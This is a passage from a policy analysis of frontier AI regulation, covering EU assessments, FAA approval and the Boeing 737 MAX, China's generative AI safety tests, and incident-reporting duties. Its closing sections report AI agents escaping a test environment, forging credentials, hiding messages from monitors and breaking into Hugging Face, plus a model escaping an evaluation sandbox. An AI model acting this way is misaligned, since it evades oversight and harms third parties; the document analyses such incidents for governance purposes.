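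No body has been designated to judge such tests, either. The 2026 regulation created codes that describe what a notified body is competent to assess, including one for generative AI and another for emerging technologies such as AI agents. But these two are add-ons to the codes for biometric systems and regulated products. No code covers a general-purpose model on its own, and a body qualified to assess face recognition may have no staff who understand virology.

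The rules on access to the model would also have to change. Making access a last resort may suit a CV-sorting tool, because assessors can learn a good deal about it from documents, but for a frontier model it would delay the most informative part of the assessment.

The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market. A certificate required for sale would therefore miss harm from training or internal use, as would a review at release.

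A developer would keep changing its model after putting it on sale. The scheme requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but it exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the maker described those changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. That could work for a medical scanner that adjusts to a hospital's equipment, but a frontier developer would struggle to describe its changes beforehand because new capabilities can emerge unpredictably in training. If every such update needed a new certificate and each assessment took three months, a notified body could complete only four assessments a year for a model that its developer updated every month.

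## Approval before release, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Most makers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will certify their own products. Approval before release is stricter because a public authority has to agree first. The maker has to show that the product is safe and can't release it if the evidence is inconclusive. Emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act instead require officials to show that a model is dangerous, often after people have started using it.

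Aircraft and drugs are the best-known American examples of products that need approval before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for frontier AI, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The FAA issues a type certificate for a design, which covers every aircraft built to it. The manufacturer first discusses the design with the FAA and files an application. They then work out which tests would show that the aircraft meets federal safety regulations. The manufacturer load-tests the structure on the ground, exposes prototypes to extreme conditions and flies them in many kinds of weather. Once the FAA has verified the results, the manufacturer can build and sell the aircraft. The FAA continues to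 monitor the design in service.

Many of the regulations are precise. For example, an airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and everyone aboard must be able to evacuate within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits.

*Certified Safe* calls the process remarkably successful, because only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010 despite more than ten million flights a year. That count leaves out the 737 MAX crashes, which involved Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. It is also out of date, since a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.

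### A new system on a 1967 design

The MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing therefore needed only an amended type certificate, which the FAA granted on March 8, 2017. This route spares a manufacturer from proving again what decades of service have shown, but it can preserve old weaknesses. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The FAA let Boeing leave this system out of the MAX after the company argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive.

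The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but many of its main findings are based on Boeing's own emails and records.

The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

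Boeing and the FAA both failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. The committee's findings show that the FAA knew little about the system.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a reaction within four seconds. | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. |
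| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. | The committee found no evidence that anyone passed this on. |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speeds. | Hours later the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. |

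After redesigning MCAS, Boeing didn't repeat its analysis of how the system could fail, so its safety analysis described a weaker system than the one in the aircraft.

The approval process also gave Boeing a financial reason to make the change look small. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the FAA's decision could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

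After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft model as evidence that the regulatory system was flawed.

### Boeing employees who represented the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. They know the design well but work for the company. At least four of these representatives knew about the 10-second simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 another representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the two crashes, but didn't report them to the FAA.

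Not all of these failures broke FAA rules. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When FAA specialists objected to a Boeing design, as they did with lightning protection on the 787, their managers sometimes overruled them.

### When a modified model needs fresh approval

Frontier developers update their models so often that requiring approval for every change would delay even fixes for security flaws. But if developers decided which changes were important enough to report, they would have the same motive to play down changes as the Boeing employees who avoided calling MCAS new.

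A regulator could instead require the same tests after every update, and new approval if the results changed by more than a set amount. Each update should be compared with the last approved version, to prevent the gradual drift possible under the EU's Code of Practice. Suppose a developer may raise a model's score on a test of biological skill by 5% without approval. If the developer compares each update only with the previous one, 12 updates could raise the score by 80%, since 1.05^12 is about 1.8. A second 5% increase would already require approval if the comparison were with the approved version.

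Fixed tests can miss a new kind of danger, so some changes should need approval regardless of the model's test scores. Connecting a model to laboratory equipment is an obvious example.

### Who can check the developer's work

An AI regulator would start with less expertise than the FAA had. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that testing frontier models requires access to the models, up-to-date methods and the developers' own talent, and that the US government currently has none of these. The government does have classified intelligence and weapons expertise, but it lacks workable ways to share them with the people who test models.

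Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, having government staff do the assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. A regulator without enough staff might be tempted to delegate the tests to developers' employees. It would not have to run every test itself, but it would need enough specialists to choose the tests, repeat some of them and notice when a developer's account of a change left something out. An EU notified body is at least separate from the manufacturer, though it may know less about the product than the manufacturer's employees do.

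### Proposals for frontier models

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would instead create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and supply information, and those that released an advanced system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so it is closer to compulsory testing than to approval.

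*Certified Safe* goes further. Its process would apply to any model above a large compute threshold and would have four stages:

1. Before training, the developer submits its plans and a forecast of the model's capabilities. The regulator checks its safety and security measures before authorising the training.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
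3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document setting the conditions for its release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

Starting oversight before training matters because someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before its release. Early oversight could also make it harder for a developer to use an unapproved model internally. The second stage would be the hardest because nobody has a complete list of testable requirements for frontier models like the aviation rules on structures and evacuation. *Certified Safe* identifies five major challenges, including writing that list and designing reliable experiments for it.

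The companies disagree about how much power the regulator should have. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes a compulsory government evaluation before release. But the evaluator couldn't block the model, Khan notes, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime like the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse a release. The bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn was weaker, since officials would have to persuade a court before doing either.

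### The comparison with drugs

American drug law once had a deadline similar to the one OpenAI proposes. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, later refused to approve thalidomide, which caused birth defects, mostly abroad. After this, in 1962, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and also required evidence that drugs worked.

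A company tests a drug for toxicity and then runs several rounds of clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients. FDA experts typically take six to ten months to review the results. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, has warned of "pitfalls" in applying this kind of regulation to frontier AI.

The comparison with drug approval is flawed in several ways. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, whereas a frontier model has countless uses and its developer keeps changing it. Trial patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, so a trial is a reasonable guide to the side effects they will have. But the worst harms from a model may come from attackers who keep trying until something works, and no regulator could run a controlled trial of a biological attack.

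But the FDA's oversight of trial design would transfer well to AI. The agency oversees the design of a trial as well as its results, so a company can't easily choose a convenient test after seeing how its drug performed. A developer under the Illinois law can do something close to that, because it can rewrite its safety framework after a bad result.

### Safety cases

A regulator that can't yet write a full list of requirements could ask for a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The developer breaks its main claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and lists the assumptions that connect them. This fits Schuett and colleagues' view that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules.

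For instance, a developer might claim that offering a model through its own website for a year would add no more than one in 10,000 to the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. The claims and figures below are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How an assessor might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives novices little help | 60 novices with the model did no better at laboratory tasks than 60 without it | Show that the trial was too small to detect a real difference, or repeat it with people who are better at using AI |
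| Safeguards block dangerous requests | Specialists failed to get past them in 500 hours | Bring in a new team and find one method that works reliably |
| Staff would catch an attacker within a day | The company's records of internal drills | Send dangerous requests from an ordinary customer account without warning the staff |
| Nobody can steal the model | A security firm's report | Check whether the report covered employees and contractors |

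An assessor can accept every piece of evidence and still reject the argument. Suppose each of the first three claims has a 10% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if the developer's testers didn't know a technique that attackers use, that same gap may have led them to underestimate the model, overestimate the safeguards and run unrealistic drills. The chance that all three claims are false could then be as high as 10%.

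Boeing's argument for MCAS depended on pilots recognising a malfunction and reacting in time. The simulator result contradicted that assumption, but an assessor could have used it only if Boeing had disclosed it. A regulator should therefore require developers to submit unfavourable results and the arguments they rejected.

Safety cases can also become a formality. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft type that had flown for 30 years was already safe. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating an earlier model's clean record as evidence that its successor is safe.

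### The voluntary American review

The closest the United States comes to a general approval process is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order says that its section on these measures does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

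By late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models and the White House was urging Meta to join, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). The Next Web reported that the White House finished the framework in August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Companies including those three and Meta met officials on August 4 and agreed to it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

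Most of what is known about the framework comes from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but doesn't clearly define which capabilities or risks qualify. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be excluded. Companies should submit models that are almost ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and even the developer's own employees have limited access. That could reduce the risks from internal use, but only for the last few weeks before release.

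A developer could receive an alarming result and still release its model without breaking the order. But according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, a model designated as covered is a strong candidate for export controls. That prospect could discourage developers from asking whether their models qualify.

Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass it, but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models first. These centres don't rely on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

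### The argument for approval, premise by premise

The case for approval starts from the premise that some harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a model that strangers have downloaded, or undo an epidemic, so a penalty afterwards comes too late. Opponents can reply that developers run most frontier models on their own computers and can switch them off within hours, so a gradual release might reveal faults before they do much harm. This is a good answer for faults that appear slowly, but switching off a model doesn't help if an attacker has already saved the instructions for a weapon. The premise is strongest for open-weight models, which the American review seems to leave out.

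Supporters also argue that developers spend too little on safety because outsiders bear most of the harm from an accident. The usual objection is that lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation already give it reason to be careful, and that stricter liability would be simpler than approval. Boeing is a strong counterexample because it risked lawsuits and the loss of its best-selling aircraft, the MAX, to avoid a much smaller cost, although having to win approval didn't make it careful either.

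The third premise, that the regulator can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, is the weakest. Existing tests can miss rare failures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Approval can still be worthwhile if the regulator makes mistakes, depending on what each kind of mistake costs. It is worth having if

p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × C + D

where p is the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe, d is the chance that the regulator catches such a model, H is the harm avoided, f is the chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, C is the cost of that refusal, and D is the cost of the routine delay.

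For a model worth $20 billion a year to society, a 30-day review costs about $1.6 billion in lost benefits, and wrongly holding the model back for another three months costs $5 billion. If the regulator catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 20% of safe ones, requiring approval to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth the cost when the chance that the model would cause one is above roughly one in 300. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, the threshold is about one in 30,000. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would reject approval in both cases, so much of the disagreement is about this probability, which nobody can measure well.

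The calculation probably overstates the loss from a short delay, since people could keep using older models in the meantime. A review as long as the FDA's would be harder to defend, because a developer might have a successor ready before the review ended. Delay can also hurt defenders who need a new model to find flaws in their own software. Early access for trusted partners is meant to reduce that problem, but the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

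Requiring approval could also entrench the largest companies. If an application cost $30 million, that would be 0.3% of a $10 billion development budget but 30% of a $100 million one. *Certified Safe* replies that few companies would need approval, because reaching dangerous capabilities takes so much investment. But some safe models could still exceed its compute threshold, and Khan describes evaluation requirements as a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. Governments could reduce the cost to small companies by charging them lower fees and offering free testing.

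Even exempt companies could lose business if customers came to prefer "government-approved" models. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers already worry about this with the voluntary review, and that they don't know whether they could submit their models.

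## China's numerical tests for generative AI services

China has had numerical tests for public AI services since 2024. They are the clearest example of prescriptive rules for AI models now in force, while American proposals to approve frontier models still lack an agreed list of tests. A developer must ask its model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Most of those risks concern prohibited or unlawful content, and none concerns catastrophic harm.

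### From a broad regulation to a list of numbers

Seven Chinese central government departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on July 10, 2023, and the measures took effect that August, according to Conventus Law (2023). They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not companies that use a model only in-house.

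Article 17 also requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A popular chatbot easily fits that description. An application that simply calls a model already on file needs only a local registration. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 applications had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The list includes DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

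Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the CAC's review of filings as cautious in practice. The regulator may also take down a public service that hasn't filed, particularly a large one. For a developer, the filing requirement therefore works much like approval before release.

The pass marks come from a separate document. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. It sets the standard for the Article 17 assessment, according to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the current text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect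 on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies don't have to follow by law, but this one is intended to support the filing process, so developers have a strong reason to use it.

### The current numbers

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions, drawn at random from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% contain none |
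| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
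| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |

The developer runs the first test twice, once with human graders and once with software, and the model has to reach 90% both times.

A model that refused every question would score 100% on the first test, because it would produce no harmful content, but it would exceed the limit on wrongful refusals. The questions a model should answer have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't block every sensitive topic and still pass.

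The 90% requirement applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a developer can't pass by adding a keyword filter to a model that would otherwise fail. This is sensible because Chinese developers often release their models' weights, and people who download a model don't have to use the developer's filter.

Only the 90% pass mark and the 5% limit on data sources appear among the standard's requirements. The other figures in the table are in an appendix of reference methods. Under the requirements, the model must always refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. No model is likely to manage that every time, so the appendix's 95% and 5% thresholds make the duty workable by allowing some errors.

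One rule became less exact in 2025. Under TC260-003, companies were to act, for example by suspending service, when a user entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The newer standard lets each company choose the number.

### Who runs the tests

Under TC260-003, the developer can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report, which the developer submits with its filing.

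The developer also writes the questions. The appendix calls for at least 50 on each of the 17 risks that involve political content, violence or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the developer can choose how to distribute the rest. No rule sets how difficult the questions must be. One company might test for the promotion of violence by asking for it outright, which most models would refuse, while another might hide the request in a short story. Both would need 90% to pass, even though the second test would be harder.

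The CAC could repeat any of these tests with its own questions, since the standard also serves as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators. But neither TC260-003 nor the newer standard requires it to do so or specifies what officials check beyond the developer's report, so developers can't tell from these texts how closely anyone will examine their claim to have reached the pass mark.

Companies also can't tell exactly what happens if they fall short. TC260-003 allows a report to conclude that a service "partially" meets the requirements. A company whose model scored 87% could explain what it had tried and how it planned to improve, or show that some other measure was just as safe. The 2025 standard marks each item compliant or non-compliant but attaches no penalty to a failure. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that its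 stricter measures are enforceable, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

### What a rule must say about retries

A pass mark based on a random sample leaves some room for luck. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 88% of all the questions a developer might ask. In a test of 1,000 questions it will average 880 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of about 10, so it needs to do roughly two standard deviations better than usual to reach 900. If the questions are independent, the probability is:

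P(at least 900 acceptable) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.88^k × 0.12^(1000 − k), for k from 900 to 1,000, ≈ 0.027

The model should fail, and it passes a single test only about 2.7% of the time. If the developer can try ten times with fresh questions and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 1 − (1 − 0.027)^10, or about 24%, with no change to the model or the pass mark.

Banning retries would unfairly reject some good models that fail by chance. A model with a true rate of 91% fails a single test about one time in eight. Allowing a second attempt reduces its chance of failing both times to under 2%, while raising the 88% model's chance of passing only to about 5%.

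Raising the pass mark to 91% would cut the 88% model's chance of passing at least once in ten attempts to between 1% and 2%, but the 91% model would then fail almost half its tests. A simpler solution is to keep the pass mark at 90% and add up the results of every attempt. Over ten tests, the 88% model would need 9,000 acceptable answers out of 10,000, which is about six standard deviations above its average, so it would practically never pass. The 91% model would still almost always pass.

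Adding up the results only works if the regulator knows about all of them. A rule on retries would therefore need to make developers report every attempt, including private rehearsals with the official questions. It would also need to set how many attempts a model gets, who draws the new questions, and how much a developer must change a failed model before its count starts again. Without that minimum, a developer could make a trivial change after each failure and discard the earlier scores.

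The Chinese standard has no rule on retries. It also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retest it, and it doesn't require them to keep the assessment questions separate. Suppose a developer trains its model on half of a 2,000-question bank until it handles 99% of those questions well, while it still handles only 88% of unfamiliar questions well. A random draw from that bank will average 93.5%, and the model will almost always pass on the first attempt.

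### What a score of 90% leaves out

The tests cost little to grade, because a grader who spent two minutes on each answer would finish 1,000 in about 33 hours. A breach is also easy to identify after grading, because a service fails if fewer than 900 of the 1,000 answers are acceptable.

The grading is less certain, because the 31 risks include harming the national image and violating business ethics, and two honest graders could easily disagree about either. If they disagreed on 30 answers out of 1,000, one might report 91% and the other 88%. Under the standard, developers should write down how they identify each risk, but each sets its own criteria.

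An overall average can also hide a serious weakness. A risk with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 will contribute about 25 to a sample of 1,000. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5% if it passed the rest, and the standard sets no minimum score for each risk.

The 31 risks don't explicitly include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. Giving instructions for growing a pathogen might count as endangering national security or someone's health, but developers don't have to include a question about it. Even if they did, a 90% pass mark would be far too low for biological weapons. If each attempt had a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, an attacker who tried ten phrasings of a request would have a 65% chance of getting at least one.

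A higher pass mark wouldn't solve this, because the tests measure what a model will write, and catastrophic risk also depends on what it can do. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens without removing its knowledge of them, and someone who downloads the weights may be able to undo that training. The tests also don't cover how a model acts when it can use a computer, and adding more questions about prohibited content wouldn't change that. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a restricted environment that the British AI Security Institute was using to test it.

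Under a general clause in TC260-003, companies were to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for models that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The clause had no test or threshold, and the 2025 standard leaves it out.

### How Chinese policy treats frontier risks

China deals with catastrophic risk mainly in a separate series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which TC260 produces under the CAC's guidance and which have no legal force of their own. The first, from September 2024, included the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Framework 2.0, published a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control, as The Straits Times reports. It also introduced principles for grading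 risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw in it growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models.

TC260 released the third version of its AI safety framework on September 14, 2026 (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people might become unable to predict and control its pace and direction. A similar concern motivated METR's study of automated research at Anthropic. The framework also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

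The measures that do put duties on companies are either broad or aimed at other harms. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that under these guidelines developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from agents' improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The duty to "improve" is as open-ended as the EU's duty to mitigate.

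A binding regulation on AI companions, also from 2026, bans virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A University of Cologne blog post describes what appears to be the same regulation, which requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a security assessment once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These requirements are much more exact than the agent guidelines. Chinese regulators are evidently still willing to write numbers into rules, but they have done so for things that are easy to count.

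A new state-led safety benchmark for AI models has a similar emphasis. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the clause created no new binding duties for developers.

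Chinese officials are paying more attention to catastrophic risk. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and in September the minister of state security called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But it isn't clear that this will lead to strict rules. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged in May that the government had put AI safety on its agenda without deciding what it thought about it. AI Safety in China reports that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks,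 a more immediate danger that the national standard also doesn't test for.

Officials say they are speeding up research into a broader AI law. Until China passes one, the courts may have to deal with some of the harms the tests miss. A 2026 opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. If a model contributed to a disaster, its developer could point to the model's passing score as evidence of care, and a court would have to decide how much a test of prohibited content proved about that danger.

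## One incident under each law: how enforceable the duties are

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Both companies have published accounts of the incident. It was a cyberattack and a loss of control, two of the main dangers that frontier AI laws address, but it isn't clear that the California, New York or Illinois law would have required OpenAI to report it.

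### What happened

The models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and agents stuck on them searched for answers elsewhere. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part.

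| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | During training, an agent reaches the internet without permission. An internal OpenAI team notices, but the leaders who handle the July 5 incident don't learn how significant this was. |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal server. It closes some gaps, rebuilds the server and resumes testing. |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems. |
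| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity, and staff begin stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models or datasets, but it was still checking whether customer data was affected. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) said in updates to its first statement that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that it had never intended to release the research model.

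OpenAI monitored many of its training runs but not these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. No law required OpenAI's full report or the separate investigation that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models that can't be trusted, published on the same day.

The comparison below assumes that every law was fully in force in July and that both models passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

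### When losing control counts as an incident

Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The text from the Illinois General Assembly covers four situations:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, causes death or bodily injury;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
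- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but neither company reported any injuries, so the loss-of-control clause wouldn't apply. If the agents had broken into a hospital and a patient had died as a result, the clause would have applied. The harm also appears to have been far below the catastrophic threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

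That leaves deception. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials and hid messages to one another in systems that weren't built for communication, which could well count as deceptive techniques. OpenAI could reply that it was running a hacking test, but the test was meant to measure how well models exploit software, and deceiving OpenAI wasn't part of the task. It is harder to establish that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which suggests that it did, but a lawyer for the company could answer that stealing test answers is far less serious than causing $1 billion in damage.

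The developer makes this judgement first. If it concludes that the clause doesn't apply, it files nothing, and officials may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

California's law, which was already in force in July, uses essentially the same definition, and New York's follows the same template. California allows 15 days to report to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

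The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the injury condition. It lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident without further qualification, so OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion to the Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the report. Unauthorised access to a model's weights would also be reportable, even if nobody was hurt.

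The bill doesn't define loss of control. The term could be read broadly enough to include an agent that deletes a file it was told to leave alone. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and did something similar in one of every 10,000, the company would owe the government 100 reports a day. On a narrow reading, a model might have to escape its developer's systems altogether to count. The Under Secretary would probably need to issue guidance before the duty worked well.

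The choice of reading also affects when the 72 hours begin. They start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If an agent's unauthorised internet access in late May was a loss of control, and the internal team's knowledge counts as the company's, the report was due around the end of May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the incident began only when agents attacked another company, OpenAI had until July 23.

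### The EU's research exemption

Under the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. Counting from July 20, OpenAI had until July 25. It seems to have met that deadline. A Commission official told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew (Foo, 2026, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It is unknown whether the companies told the Commission everything a formal report requires.

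The AI Act may not have applied at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned a contained test, but its models turned it into a real-world one. MLex (2026) reports that the Act doesn't make clear how the exemption works in that case.

The law may also treat the two models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, so OpenAI had a continuing duty to manage its risks. The research model did most of the damage, but OpenAI has a stronger case that the exemption covers it, because the company never meant to sell it. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

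Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this wasn't enough for legal certainty and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered such cases. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued against reading the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent enters the real world. His reading fits the Act's purpose better, since loss of control is one of the risks developers must address. But a court deciding whether to uphold a large fine would also look closely at the wording of the exemption, which gives OpenAI a serious argument.

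### Whether OpenAI broke a duty

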